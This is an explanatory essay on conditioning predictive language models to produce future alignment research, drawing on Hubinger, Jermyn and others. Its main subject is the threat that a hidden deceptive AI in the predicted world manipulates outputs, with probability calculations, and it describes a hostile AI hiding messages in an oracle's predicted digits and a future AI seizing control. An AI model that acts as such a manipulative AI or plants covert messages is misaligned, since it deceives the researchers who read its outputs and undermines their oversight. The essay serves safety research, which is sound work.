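# Keeping conditioning prompts plausible with short research steps, present-day settings and worlds without advanced AI

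## Asking a predictor for research that has not been done

A large language model is a computer program that developers train on a very large collection of documents to predict which piece of text comes next. Some AI safety researchers have proposed showing such a model the opening of a piece of research that nobody has written yet and letting it predict the rest. In the boldest version, the opening is the title page of a paper that solves the AI alignment problem, which is the problem of getting AI systems to reliably pursue what their developers intend. If the prediction were good enough, people would have the research without waiting for anyone to do it.

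The proposal treats the model as a predictor, which outputs a prediction of what it will observe next, given what it has observed so far, and pursues no goal of its own. The title page is the condition (also called a "conditional"), which is the text or other observation that researchers give the predictor and that it treats as having occurred. Researchers usually supply a condition as a prompt, though further training can have a similar effect.

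Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, tried a small version of this on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They gave it the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it continued with a text explaining that no single solution exists. This is a reasonable prediction, because a document with that title on today's internet would almost certainly not contain a solution. They then put "ARC Technical Report" before the title, referring to the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation. This time the model wrote the introduction to a report that claimed to present the full solution. Naming a source changed the kind of document the model predicted, but the text only claimed to have a solution, and nothing in the sample indicates that the model could have given one. This GPT-3.5 was also a post-trained model, meaning it had been trained further to follow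 instructions. The same addition did not seem to work on an older base model, which was trained only to predict text.

A serious attempt would give the model much more than a title. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (james.lucassen and evhub, 2022; evhub is Evan Hubinger's forum username) describes a prompt made of manufactured documents. To have the model predict text from a world in which everyone suddenly agrees to work on alignment, the researchers would write the press statements, news articles and publications that such a world would have left on the internet. They would then add a title such as "Overview of Alignment Research 2020-2030" and run the model.

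The discussion developed over a few months of 2022 on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers in the field publish and debate. Hubinger had asked there whether, when a model plays a helpful-looking character called Alice, varying the condition could reveal whether Alice was deceptive. In June, Jermyn (2022) answered in *Conditioning Generative Models* that traps might expose an Alice who betrays people openly but not one who does it subtly. He suggested instead having the model predict human researchers who work on alignment for two thousand years in a world that has banned research into more capable machine learning. In July, the forum user Jozdien published *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, crediting the underlying strategy to another pseudonymous writer, Janus. Later that month, Jermyn asked how much of his plan would still work if the model could not handle worlds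 very different from our own. The post with the manufactured documents followed in September. The 2023 paper, by Hubinger, Jermyn and three co-authors, collected and extended these arguments.

### The camera

Hubinger and colleagues take their idea of a predictor from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, an earlier report by Paul Christiano and co-authors. In that report's example, a diamond lies in a vault, a camera points at it, and a model predicts what the camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera so that the image stays the same, the correct prediction is the same as if the diamond were still there.

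A language model also has a camera in an extended sense, namely the whole procedure its developers used to turn the world into training data. People write about some of what happens, and some of that writing reaches the internet. The developers' software collects part of it, filters it and cuts it into the units the model processes. The model learns to predict the output of this procedure. To do so well, it needs some representation of the world that the text came from, because what people write depends heavily on their surroundings. Hubinger and colleagues therefore find it implausible that a very capable model could work only by imitating one author at a time. They expect the representation to be uneven, with more detail about a writer's immediate surroundings and less about distant matters that hardly affect the text.

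Given a title page, the predictor in this picture first infers which states of the world could have put that page in the data and estimates how likely each one is. It then predicts how the document would continue in those worlds. If the most likely source is an over-ambitious blog post or a joke, the continuation will be one too. Hubinger and colleagues note that "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would make a great title for an April Fools' post. The predictor can also infer facts about the past. In their example, if we learn that we will dig up buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we can be fairly sure it was already in the ground yesterday.

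The two steps are meant as a way of thinking about how a predictor might work, not as a description of its internals. When a reader of the forum version doubted that models contain anything like this, Hubinger and colleagues replied that they did not expect literal backward inference either.

A condition selects likely worlds that fit it, which may not be the best or most extreme ones. In Jozdien's example, a request for a lot of paperclips yields a person who buys them at a shop, whereas a system built to maximise paperclips might do something far more drastic. This difference is much of the appeal of predictors. But the most likely world behind a strange request depends on the information available to the model, and it may be one that the researchers never considered.

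Hubinger and colleagues show this with the condition that Hubinger moves out of the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wants to go home to his family. A model with more information, including that he grew up in the Bay Area, can rule that out. It might infer an earthquake instead, because even a very advanced model is unlikely to be able to predict earthquakes and so has little basis for excluding one. The same condition can therefore lead to predictions set in an ordinary year or in the aftermath of a disaster. A better model is not automatically easier to steer, because it can rule out more of the ordinary explanations, including the one its users had in mind.

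The model receives everything through its camera, so researchers can condition it only on observations, not on facts. In the comments under his first post, Jermyn said he would allow conditioning on a physical newspaper reporting that "BigLab" has solved the alignment problem. He would not allow the bare statement that BigLab has solved it, or that Alice is not deceptive, because he saw no way to condition the model on such facts. A reader objected that the newspaper is equally consistent with a world where BigLab is wrong, perhaps because a deceptive AI contributed to the error, and Jermyn agreed.

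Adding observations narrows the possibilities. To counter the April Fools' reading, Hubinger and colleagues would show the textbook online on several days other than April 1st, along with technical analyses from other sources and cryptographically signed testimonials from researchers. This evidence would be hard to reconcile with a parody, but it would still be consistent with an author able to fake all of it.

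### What the proposal takes for granted

The plan requires a model that really is a predictor. Good predictions during training do not prove this, because an agent with its own aims might also predict well for as long as doing so served those aims. No choice of condition would make such an agent's output trustworthy. Hubinger and colleagues think training a model purely on text is relatively unlikely to produce such an agent, mainly because prediction is a simple goal to learn. Whether the post-trained models now in use still count as predictors is disputed.

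The model must also be very capable, and it must stay accurate under conditions far from anything in its training data. james.lucassen and evhub write that it must be "as competent as we need it to be (very)". The earliest proposals ask for thousands of years of predicted history, and one commenter under Jermyn's first post objected that no model could simulate the planet accurately over any length of time. Jermyn replied that he was using "simulation" loosely. He meant a model that understood how people think well and knew some basic facts about the physical world, such as that human bodies are fragile, and he did not expect it to track individual cells. This makes the demand less absurd, but it leaves open how far such a prediction could run before it diverged from anything a real society would do.

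Finally, the model has to choose each output only for its accuracy as a prediction. The literature calls such a model myopic. It does not alter an early answer to make later ones easier to get right, or try to turn the world into a supercomputer to make better predictions. It may well describe an agent that does these things if the predicted world contains one.

James.lucassen and evhub also stipulate that their model gives no weight to the possibility that its whole world is a simulation run by, say, aliens, and that it assumes nobody in the predicted world reads the output of any copy of itself. The second stipulation matters because a prediction that people read can change what happens. A forecast that a share price will fall can cause the selling that makes it fall, and a model that took such effects into account might pick whichever forecast was most likely to make itself come true.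 Hubinger and colleagues instead list both simulation and self-fulfilling predictions among the major challenges, and they doubt that choosing conditions carefully can deal with the simulation problem.

### Why the predicted authors should be human

People usually use language models as assistants. If the model is a predictor, this means asking it to predict what an AI would say next. Hubinger and colleagues think this is highly unsafe once models are powerful, because the predicted AI may be unsafe. They compare the model to a human researcher trying to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write. Trusting his output would be unwise even though he is no smarter than other researchers. Hubinger and colleagues expect text by people, even rare and unusual people, to be fairly safe, so they want the model to predict the most useful things that humans could write.

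A predictor may still attribute a text to an AI when the prompt doesn't mention AI authors. When researchers gave a GPT-3.5 model the heading "The future of AI", it produced some bland paragraphs on jobs and society and ended by saying that an AI had written them. The researchers concede that the model's additional training may have made such a remark more likely, so the sample is weak evidence by itself, but their concern doesn't depend on it. An exceptionally strong game of chess was evidence of exceptional human players in 1990, but by 2022 it was evidence of a computer. As AI systems improve at research, excellent research will start to be evidence of an AI author.

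Predicting only humans also limits what one can ask for. Hubinger and colleagues set the limit at roughly what a group of highly capable people could achieve under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. If a request is for something beyond any conceivable human society, the predicted author will almost certainly be an AI. The researchers hope that work within this limit would be enough to align the next, more powerful generation of models.

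### Two routes to a hidden AI

The failure these writers fear most involves a hidden AI, a deceptive AI in the predicted world that arranges the observations to manipulate whoever reads the prediction. Other names for it in the literature are "manipulative AGI" and "malign superintelligence". The hidden AI need not exist in reality. A predicted world without a hidden AI is a natural world. If the most likely world behind the title page contains a hidden AI, the predictor writes the paper that this AI would have written, and researchers who follow the paper may put its designs into practice. James.lucassen and evhub make the worst-case assumption that a single such prediction is a total loss. That is harsh, because a predictor of modest ability would reproduce a superintelligence's text only roughly. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge this but consider even a rough guess dangerous enough.

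Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions* (2022) describes two ways this can happen. The first depends on the horizon, which is how far past the starting date the predicted events run. There is a decent chance that somebody will have built a deceptive AI fifty years from now, so a prediction that runs that far may include one. The second can happen even over a short horizon. If the condition is that someone publishes an apparently perfect solution to alignment next year, ordinary human progress is such an improbable explanation that a deceptive AI already at work becomes a serious alternative. Shortening the horizon therefore reduces the first danger but increases the second, because it leaves less time for anyone to build a dangerous AI but makes the same amount of progress harder to believe.

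Three techniques are meant to keep a request away from both. Researchers can ask for only a little research at a time, such as the next five years of the Alignment Forum, and divide a large problem among separate predictions. They can use present-day anchoring, which ties the condition to the current date and to real people, institutions and publications. Or they can write an AI-free condition, which describes events that make advanced AI absent or delayed in the predicted world, such as a United States ban on exporting machine learning chip designs.

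## Why an improbable request points to a hidden AI

All three techniques rest on the same argument from probability. A hidden AI may have been very unlikely to begin with, but it becomes the better explanation for the requested text if people were even less likely to produce that text themselves.

James.lucassen and evhub consider an extremely capable hidden AI that knows people in other worlds run predictions, works out which conditions they will use, and arranges events to meet any of them with a probability of about 1. They suggest that the AI may do this because it believes it is inside somebody's prediction, or because it cares about worlds where it never came to exist, even though it has no use for fake alignment research in its own world. If people in those other worlds predict its world and then build what they read about, it gains influence over them. An AI that already controlled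 the planet could easily spare the resources for a thousand years of fake research.

Hubinger and colleagues accept that many hidden AIs might have no interest in this. But the predictor only has to assign some probability to one that does, and it can do so without having seen text written by such an AI.

### The calculation

Let n be the probability that the predictor gives to a natural world before it sees the condition, so that the prior for a hidden AI is 1 − n. Let c be the probability that the condition comes true in a natural world. Natural worlds that meet the condition then have a combined probability of nc. Worlds with a hidden AI all meet it, by assumption, so they keep their full 1 − n. Bayes' rule discards every world that fails the condition and compares what remains:

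P(natural world, given the condition) = nc / (nc + 1 − n)

If n = 0.999, then out of a million worlds, 999,000 are natural and 1,000 contain a hidden AI. A condition with c = 0.1 leaves 99,900 natural worlds and all 1,000 with a hidden AI, so the risk that the prediction comes from a hidden AI is about 1%. With c = 0.001, only 999 natural worlds remain, and the risk is about 50%. With c = 0.00001, about ten remain, and the risk is about 99%. The risk rises because less probable conditions rule out more of the natural worlds, while the number of worlds with a hidden AI stays the same.

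The same calculation for other priors shows how much depends on n:

| Probability of the condition in natural worlds (c) | Risk if n = 0.99 | Risk if n = 0.999 | Risk if n = 0.999999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 0.001 | 91% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.00001 | 99.9% | 99% | 9% |

The prior therefore sets a lowest safe probability for any condition. When c is roughly equal to the prior for a hidden AI, the prediction is as likely to come from a hidden AI as from people, and when c is lower, the hidden AI is the more likely source. Researchers need a much higher c to keep the risk small. With n = 0.999, keeping it at 1% requires a condition that has about one chance in ten of coming true naturally, which rules out most of the requests that made the proposal attractive.

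No condition about future events can push the risk below 1 − n either, because an AI that already exists and can fake any observation could also fake evidence that no such AI exists. At best, a condition can reduce a separate risk that the formula leaves out, which is that somebody builds a hidden AI during the predicted events.

Nobody knows what n would be for a very capable model. Hubinger and colleagues think the prior for a hidden AI could be quite high by the time anyone has trained such a model, if only because of uncertainty about what is happening inside other AI companies. James.lucassen and evhub point out, however, that if our world contains no hidden AI, a model that knows our world in detail might give the possibility much less weight than we do. They also mention removing documents that make a hidden AI seem likely from the training data, but the model would then lose some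 of the knowledge that makes its predictions useful.

Hubinger and colleagues conclude that predicting the future is fairly safe if misaligned AI was already unlikely, but very dangerous if it was likely. Unless the danger can be separated from that likelihood, the method works only where people were going to be safe anyway.

### When a prediction is never worth running

A 50% risk of disaster may be acceptable to somebody who expects disaster anyway. James.lucassen and evhub use this idea to derive an outer limit on which conditions are worth using. Let s be the chance of success by other means, such as ordinary research, and make the generous assumption that a prediction from a natural world guarantees success. Then the prediction can be worth running only if the chance that it comes from a natural world is at least s.

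The comparison is easiest in odds, meaning the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite. Seeing the condition divides the odds of a natural world by a factor of 1/c, so they go from n/(1 − n) to nc/(1 − n), which is c divided by the prior odds of a hidden AI. These new odds have to be at least as good as the odds of success by other means. Rearranging gives the limit, below which a condition is never worth using:

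c = odds(hidden AI) × odds(success by other means)

Researchers could rationally make less probable requests when they think ordinary work is less likely to succeed. With n = 0.999, they should never use a condition less probable than about 1 in 1,000 if they give ordinary work an even chance of succeeding. The limit rises to about 1 in 110 if they put that chance at 90%, and falls to about 1 in 9,000 if they put it at 10%.

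This limit is not a recommendation. At that point, the gain from a perfect result only just balances the risk, so any doubt about whether the predicted research is correct means the run is not worth the risk. James.lucassen and evhub expect that nobody would need to approach the limit, and that doing so would take extraordinary confidence in one's own forecasts. Researchers can always stop running predictions and let events take their course. Those who are still deciding have, by assumption, not yet met a hidden AI, so stopping looks better after each successful run, and at some point they should stop.

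The post also covers when people should predict a plan's outcome and when they should carry the plan out. If a plan would succeed in reality with probability c, it gives a natural prediction with probability nc/(nc + 1 − n). Predicting is the better option when this is larger than c, which simplifies to c < 2 − 1/n. With n = 0.999, predicting is better for practically every plan. With n = 0.6, it is better only for plans with less than a one-in-three chance of success, and with n at 0.5 or below, it is better for none.

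However, this comparison can be misleading. A plan with c = 0.00001 has a 1% chance of giving a natural prediction, about a thousand times its chance in reality, but a 99% chance of giving a message from a hidden AI. The calculation favours prediction only because it counts a failed plan as a total loss. If failure would only waste time, the limit based on odds is the better test.

### A bound that needs no scheming

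So far the argument has relied on an AI that can fit any condition. A weaker result holds without assuming anything about what an AI can do. Let C be the condition and "bad" any kind of world that researchers want to avoid. A world that is both bad and fits C can't be more probable than a bad world in general, so:

P(bad | C) = P(bad and C) / P(C) ≤ P(bad) / P(C)

If bad worlds have a probability of 0.001 and the condition has a probability of 0.1, then at most 1% of the predictions come from bad worlds. If the condition has a probability of 0.001 or less, the bound is 1 or more and offers no protection. The earlier formula is the worst case, in which every bad world fits the condition. The risk is lower than the bound if many bad worlds fail the condition, but researchers would need a reason to think they do.

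Jermyn relies on this kind of reasoning in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022). A quantilizer, an idea he takes from Jessica Taylor, picks at random from the best few per cent of the actions a trusted source would produce, whereas a maximiser picks the single best. If a quantilizer picks from the best tenth, any kind of bad action can become at most ten times as common as it was in the source. Jermyn suggested using a language model as the source. The model would describe how a good person would carry out a task, and people would sample many descriptions and keep the best.

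As the selection gets stricter, the model first describes more capable biologists, then biologists so capable that they probably don't exist, and eventually perhaps a deceptive AI posing as a biologist. Jermyn concluded that a quantilizer gains little over the model it draws on, because it becomes more dangerous as it becomes more powerful. Conditioning involves the same tradeoff, since asking for work that only one researcher in a million could produce is very strict selection, whether people do it by choosing among samples or by writing a demanding prompt.

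One reader of Jermyn's post noted that limiting how often bad actions occur limits the expected harm only if there is also a limit on the damage a single action can do, and the post gave no such limit. Another expected this statistical trade to matter less than whether the source was safe to begin with. In the calculation above, making a hidden AI a thousand times less likely helps about as much as making the condition a thousand times more likely, so the second reader has a good point if the prior probability of a hidden AI turns out to be easier to change.

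### Can the hidden AI guess the request?

The estimated risk depends heavily on the assumption that a hidden AI meets every condition, as Jermyn observed in a comment on the post by james.lucassen and evhub. The AI has to arrange its world before anybody conditions on it. If it can only guess what researchers will ask for, and guesses correctly with probability p, the chance of a natural world becomes nc / (nc + (1 − n)p). With n = 0.999 and c = 0.001, a p of 1 gives the 50% risk from the table, while a p of 0.01 gives about 1%. If p is smaller than c, the condition is evidence against a hidden AI.

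Jermyn thought researchers could deliberately lower p. They could write ten conditions that all serve their purpose and pick one at random, so that even an AI that had the whole list would guess the chosen condition only one time in ten. His example was a thousand weather patterns, any of which would push the politics of the predicted world in a useful direction.

Lucassen replied with a small example. If a helpful event happens naturally with a probability of 1/4, conditioning on it makes the odds of a hidden AI four times larger. If the researchers instead pick one of four such events at random, the AI guesses correctly a quarter of the time, which is also how often the event happens naturally, so the odds don't change. But the four events have to be mutually exclusive, or the AI could arrange all of them at once. Four mutually exclusive events with a probability of 1/4 each cover every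 possibility. The odds therefore stay the same because the researchers have only asked for one of the four to happen, which was certain without any condition.

He then gave each event a probability of 1/8. The AI still guesses correctly a quarter of the time, so the odds of a hidden AI double. Conditioning on "one of these four events happens", which has a probability of 1/2, also doubles the odds. Picking one event at random therefore has the same effect on the odds as making the vaguer request. For any number of equally likely, mutually exclusive events, both methods multiply the odds by one divided by the events' total probability.

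Jermyn accepted this and concluded that researchers should use the least specific condition that works. Lucassen wanted a proper proof before giving up on randomisation, in case it offered a benefit without a drawback in more complicated situations.

His reply deals with an AI that knows the list, but doesn't address an AI that has no idea what anyone will ask for. Hubinger and colleagues account for this case by noting that the lowest safe probability falls in proportion to the AI's chance of meeting the condition. How far it falls is hard to say. A hidden AI that wants to influence people in other worlds would presumably expect requests for alignment research, because they are obvious, but would find it much harder to predict details that researchers had no particular reason to choose.

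### Weird dances and the universal prior

An exchange in the comments on Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models* raised the more basic question of why a hidden AI should be the likelier explanation. Jermyn had guessed that a society might lack simulations of its own because a powerful religion distrusted computers. A commenter thought it more likely that a deceptive AI had taken over a couple of years earlier and was putting the world through "a bunch of weird dances" so that somebody would simulate it. The commenter's reason was that "the solomonoff prior is malign".

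The Solomonoff prior, also known as the universal prior, is a mathematical rule that gives a probability to any sequence of data. It considers every computer program that could output the sequence and gives more weight to shorter programs. According to *Am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the worry that this prior is malign goes back to a 2016 blog post by Paul Christiano. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that very short programs can simulate entire universes, and that intelligent beings will probably evolve in some of them. If these beings realise that somebody is using the prior to make decisions, they have a reason to change the predictions by changing what their universe outputs.

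Researchers had considered this in a very similar setting. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes people who want to know what a person in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. They plan to get the answer without waiting by asking a predictor based on the universal prior, but the malign prior is an obstacle.

Christiano later retold his argument as a story, in a discussion under *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. A very old civilisation discovers that its physics is equivalent to a tiny computer program, perhaps a machine with only 22 internal states. It takes this as a clue that it may be inside someone else's calculation and devotes a small fraction of its resources to controlling the output. It writes messages in clumps of matter the size of stars, runs extreme physics experiments and builds vast numbers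 of cameras, hoping the outside observer will read one of these.

Christiano's opponent objected, much as Jermyn would about guessing the condition, that the civilisation cannot see which part of its universe counts as output. In the opponent's example, 80 output instructions with three options each give 3 to the power of 80 possibilities, and intelligence does not help the civilisation choose among equally likely options. Christiano replied that the civilisation can ignore the many output rules that nobody could control and aim at many of the others at once. He added that "whatever a particular camera on Earth records" is also a very complicated output rule, so the honest explanation has no initial advantage.

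The dispute has continued. *Am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* expresses doubt that beings inside a program could understand the prior well enough to control its predictions with less computing power than it takes to use the prior. A reply argues that such gaps in computing power are common, because nearly every problem can be solved both efficiently and very inefficiently.

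Jermyn told the commenter that none of this applied to his model. A language model's prior comes from a huge amount of text about the world, and he saw no reason for it to favour short programs over things that are likely given that text. He then asked why the dancing AI should be more probable than humans who happened to do something odd. No one in the thread answered him directly.

He seems right that the Solomonoff argument doesn't carry over automatically, but the commenter's second argument doesn't need it. Researchers assume that the present is safe. A future that is very unlikely to follow from this present must get more of its probability from other pasts, and some of those contain a hidden AI. This is the calculation from earlier in the section, and it only partly answers Jermyn's question. The AI is the more likely explanation when (1 − n)p is larger than nc, and otherwise the odd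 humans are. People have founded many strange religions, so a strange condition isn't always improbable.

### The model's probabilities

The value of c covers every natural way a condition could come about, including ways the researchers never thought of. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of extremely good alignment research appearing in the present. This would be astonishing in the world as we know it, but the model could predict a slightly different world where the field is further along. Innocent differences like this limit how improbable the condition can be, and so how bizarre the predicted world can get.

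The opposite error is also possible. The calculation uses the model's probabilities, which people choosing a condition can only guess. Suppose researchers condition on a major nuclear war, which they think is unlikely but far from impossible. A model with a much better understanding of international politics might assign it a probability near zero. The condition could then fall below the lowest safe probability even though it looked acceptable to the researchers.

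Hubinger and colleagues think researchers could avoid this for future events by first eliciting the model's probabilities. They expect eliciting probabilities to be much harder for a counterfactual present, where the model may already have information that the event did not happen. James.lucassen and evhub leave open whether anybody could safely test a model's prior for a hidden AI.

### Other explanations for a strange prompt

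An improbable text might come from a hidden AI or from hard-working humans, but it might also be fiction, like the April Fools' textbook. Fiction wastes the run but doesn't endanger anyone. Hubinger and colleagues think this problem can be solved by adding observations or by training the model on documents that carry their true date and web address.

These remedies have a drawback if a hidden AI is a possible explanation, because making fiction less likely mostly raises the probability of manipulation. Suppose the chance that a title page comes from real research is 0.0001, from a joke or story 0.01, and from a hidden AI 0.001. The prediction is then about 90% likely to be fiction, 9% likely to be manipulation by a hidden AI and 1% likely to be real. Now suppose the researchers add observations that real research and a hidden AI would both match, but that make fiction a thousand times less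 likely. Real research rises to 9% and manipulation to 90%.

The model may also treat the text as a prompt, since its training data probably includes examples of people prompting other models. It might then predict the rest of a longer prompt, or the next entry in a database of prompts. Disguising a prompt is difficult because some things are easy to check but very hard to fake. A real newspaper from the future might print the prime factors of RSA-2048, a huge number that nobody is known to have factored, so researchers today couldn't include them in a fake one. Hubinger and colleagues would prefer a model that recognises a prompt but still predicts what would follow if the text were real. They consider the problem of models treating text as prompts minor, because a model that only extends prompts is useless and developers will have to fix it for commercial reasons.

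The same is largely true of a model that attributes the text to itself. Whatever it outputs is then a correct prediction of what it would output, so the prediction task no longer constrains it. Attributing the text to some other AI is much more serious. Hubinger and colleagues consider researchers feeding predicted research back into a model, which may eventually infer, correctly, that a predictive model produced it. That inference stops the improbability from growing, but it is still dangerous because the predictive model it infers may not be aligned.

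Inconsistent conditions also mostly produce useless output. If a video contains small violations of the laws of physics, the model may continue it as an animated film. Researchers could use a second AI to produce more convincing material, but the model might detect that an AI made it and start predicting that AI's output.

It is less clear what happens when the predicted people notice something strange. If a company based its decisions on simulated interviews with Bill Gates, the simulated Gates might realise from the questions how his answers were being used, and nobody knows how he would react. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this could cause a catastrophe, but they still recommend conditions that would not look suspicious to the predicted people.

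Apart from a hidden AI, the explanation they consider dangerous is that the whole world is a simulation, which they call anthropic capture. A future malign AI might run many simulations of the model's surroundings to influence its predictions. If the model gives such simulations enough probability, it may predict that the simulators will suddenly intervene and change the world, which lets them determine the output. The model might consider this likely from the start, or only after seeing a convenient coincidence, such as a random number generator producing exactly the number the researchers needed.

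Simulators who could produce any observation would affect the calculation in the same way as a hidden AI. If the prior for a hidden AI is 0.001, adding a prior of 0.004 for such a simulation raises the risk for a condition with c = 0.1 from 1% to nearly 5%. Researchers may be able to lower the prior for a hidden AI by predicting a time before anyone could have built one, but this doesn't lower the prior for a simulation, which can include any period of history.

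The argument about the universal prior matters most for anthropic capture. A model that has learned to predict one particular physical process of collecting text would never predict the contents of a simulation, because those come from a different process. But a model that searches through all the ways its data might have arisen would include simulations as a side effect, much as the Solomonoff prior does. Hubinger and colleagues expect that people will have to inspect a model's internals to find out which kind it is.

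## The view that requests should stay close to the present

If the risk rises as a condition becomes less likely to come true naturally, the safest request is for something people were going to do anyway. Alignment researchers will almost certainly publish work next year. A predictor that shows its users this work now saves them a year, and the request includes nothing that would need an unusual explanation. Predicting only a short way ahead also gives the model less time to drift away from what a real society would do.

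### Five years of the Alignment Forum

Jermyn worked out this approach in his July 2022 post on restricted conditions, where he allowed only conditions about observations made after the end of the training data, which ruled out counterfactual pasts.

Jermyn worried that a model would rely too heavily on its training data. Suppose researchers describe a past whose conditions should have prevented the industrial revolution. Because aeroplanes are common in the training data, the model may still predict a history in which industry develops and aeroplanes appear. Such histories are a narrow and improbable selection, and Jermyn thought they could lead to unpredictable output. Hubinger and colleagues describe a more specific danger. Data up to 2022 shows that there was no nuclear war in 2020. If a prompt reports one, a model trained on that data may continue the text as fiction, or as if deceptive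 superintelligences had manipulated the past.

The training data can't contradict a claim about the future in this way. Developers could also prevent contradictions about part of the past by training a model only on data from before that period, but an earlier cutoff leaves less data. Jermyn thought a cutoff before the internet would probably leave too little.

Within these limits, he proposed three ways to use a horizon of about five years, which he called "Generate", "Direct" and "Ask".

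The users request a copy of the Alignment Forum as it will look in five years to generate research. They add no special condition, so c is 1. The only dangers left are a hidden AI that already exists and an AI that somebody builds during the five years. Jermyn thought users could make the second danger very small by choosing a shorter period.

Users can direct research by adding the mild condition that researchers spend more of their time on the questions the users consider most important. Researchers change topics often enough that such a shift can be explained without a hidden AI, and Jermyn thought that directing research this way could speed up progress significantly.

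The users have the model predict five years of research, followed by the researchers' account of what they wish they had done instead. The users may disagree with this account, but they learn about the pitfalls of a research programme without spending years on it, and they can use what they learn to choose their next question. Jermyn had no objection to this, but telling the model that the predicted research already exists creates problems.

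Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking a predictive model how best to condition such models. They consider human progress here less improbable than a human solution to alignment, so the model is more likely to predict a human author. The predicted researchers might reply that they know of no safe way to do it. Learning this late would be harmful, because safety-minded developers could have used up their lead over competitors to build the predictor.

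Jermyn would run all three kinds of request in parallel and combine the results. This suits a problem that divides into separate parts, but it is much less useful if alignment requires one long chain of reasoning, since a five-year prediction contains at most five years of sequential thought. One reader still found dividing up the problem more realistic than predicting a thousand years of history, because people would probably build dangerous AI before they had a model capable of such a long prediction. Jermyn was unsure, because he thought a clever model could take shortcuts that would make a history twice as long cost less than twice as much, and that good results over short periods might persuade people to fund longer ones.

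### Messages from a future AI

Stuart Armstrong had already considered short horizons in 2019 for a different kind of system, an oracle AI that answers questions and is rewarded for accurate predictions. To keep the oracle from influencing the outcome, its users would sometimes erase a prediction without reading it, and would reward the oracle only when they did so. Another forum user had noticed that a future AI could still corrupt this setup.

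Suppose an oracle predicts a number two days ahead, and a hostile AI takes over the world after one day. The hostile AI can make the prediction come true, or give the oracle its maximum reward. In return, it wants the prediction to contain a message, perhaps hidden in the last few digits, that leads people to build a hostile AI sooner. If another oracle made a two-day prediction one day earlier, the hostile AI built sooner falls within that oracle's horizon and can offer it the same deal. A chain of such predictions could pass messages further back in time.

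This chain works only if the horizons overlap. If no oracle's horizon covers a certain date, all the oracles before that date are safe, provided that no hostile AI arises before then without their help. Armstrong also considered oracles that look only a few minutes ahead, since a hostile AI would have only those few minutes to take over the world and deliver the reward. He concluded that people could safely allow an oracle to give longer answers if its horizon was shorter. The user who had found the problem doubted that people would keep to such limits, because doing so would take worldwide coordination and looking further ahead would always be tempting.

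A predictor has no reward to bargain with, so this deal doesn't apply to it. But the amount of text people read still matters. One commenter imagined looking a month ahead when there is a 1% chance that a hostile AI arises in that month. Reading a full message from the predicted future then carries a 1% risk of disaster. Suppose people instead ask only whether some line of research has more than a 20% chance of succeeding within the month. Worlds with a hostile AI make up 1% of the total, so they can change the answer only if the chance in the other worlds is between about 19% and 20%. This makes manipulation much harder, but it requires a model that reports its probabilities, and users get only a yes or no instead of a possible paper.

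### A short horizon with a large request

Limiting the horizon is not enough if users still expect a great result. A shorter horizon leaves less time for anyone to build a hidden AI, but it also makes it less plausible that human researchers produced that result.

A small extension of the earlier formula shows both effects. Let h be the chance per year that somebody builds a hidden AI, and T the horizon in years. The probability that a world contains no hidden AI by the end is S = n(1 − h)^T. Let c be the chance that people produce the requested result within T years if no hidden AI appears, and assume that worlds with a hidden AI always produce it. Then:

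Risk = (1 − S) / (1 − S + Sc)

With n = 0.999, h = 1% and some invented values for c, the risk is as follows:

| Request | 1 year | 5 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever researchers publish | 1% (c = 1) | 5% (c = 1) | 18% (c = 1) |
| A useful partial result | 2% (c = 0.5) | 6% (c = 0.9) | 18% (c = 1) |
| A full solution to alignment | 99% (c = 0.0001) | 84% (c = 0.01) | 53% (c = 0.2) |

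Cutting the horizon from twenty years to one makes the two modest requests much safer, but it makes the full solution almost certain to come from a hidden AI. The full solution isn't safe at twenty years either, so in this example the risk is low only for modest requests with a short horizon.

The figures are pessimistic in one respect, because an AI built in the last month of a prediction would have little time to fake anything. But they may be too low for someone who expects dangerous AI soon. Such a person might put h at 10%, which raises even the first row to about 10% for one year and 41% for five. Jermyn never meant the proposed five years to be fixed, and anyone more worried now than in 2022 has reason to choose a shorter period.

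### Asking for less

The strictest form of the proposal Hubinger and colleagues call "ask for less" is to treat a request as unsafe if it calls for better work than a human would probably produce. Even if careful conditioning extends the safe range, they advise against requesting more than the model can deliver. If the model can't write a full solution to alignment, asking for one makes an AI author more likely without improving the text.

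One proposal is to keep requests right at the capability elicitation frontier, the level of the most advanced work a model can produce. To find it, researchers would list conditions from most to least probable, try them in that order, and stop when the output no longer improves.

Suppose n is 0.999 and the list contains conditions with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. If we ignore any hidden AI that somebody builds later, the risks are about 0.2%, 1%, 9% and 50%. If the third condition produces nothing better than the second, the researchers should go back to the second and never try the fourth. However, they have to accept one run with a 9% risk to find this out.

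The method also depends on judging quality correctly. A hidden AI would presumably write something very impressive, so output that keeps improving doesn't prove that the requests are still safe. Researchers would do better to set a minimum acceptable probability beforehand and use a levelling-off in quality only as a reason to stop earlier. Comparing conditions on problems whose answers people can check would also help.

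The right request changes as models improve. Hubinger and colleagues expect any method of drawing out a model's abilities to be safe at first, because the model has no dangerous ones. They expect that careful conditioning may be necessary later and will eventually stop working. Staying close to the present also becomes more restrictive over time. If nobody alive could plausibly do a task at a superhuman level, a model predicting present-day work will never do it at that level, even if it is able to.

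Researchers can also make the same request less demanding by using the least specific condition that works, as Jermyn concluded about randomisation. James.lucassen and evhub recommend thinking about specific mechanisms while planning, to help estimate probabilities, but leaving those mechanisms out of the condition.

For example, suppose researchers want to predict a world with more work on detecting deception in AI systems. They can think of five ways this could happen, such as a particular foundation doubling its grants. Each has a 2% chance, and no two can happen together. If n is 0.999, conditioning on the foundation's grants gives a risk of about 5%, while conditioning only on the increase in work gives about 1%. Specifying the foundation makes the risk almost five times as high without adding anything the researchers need.

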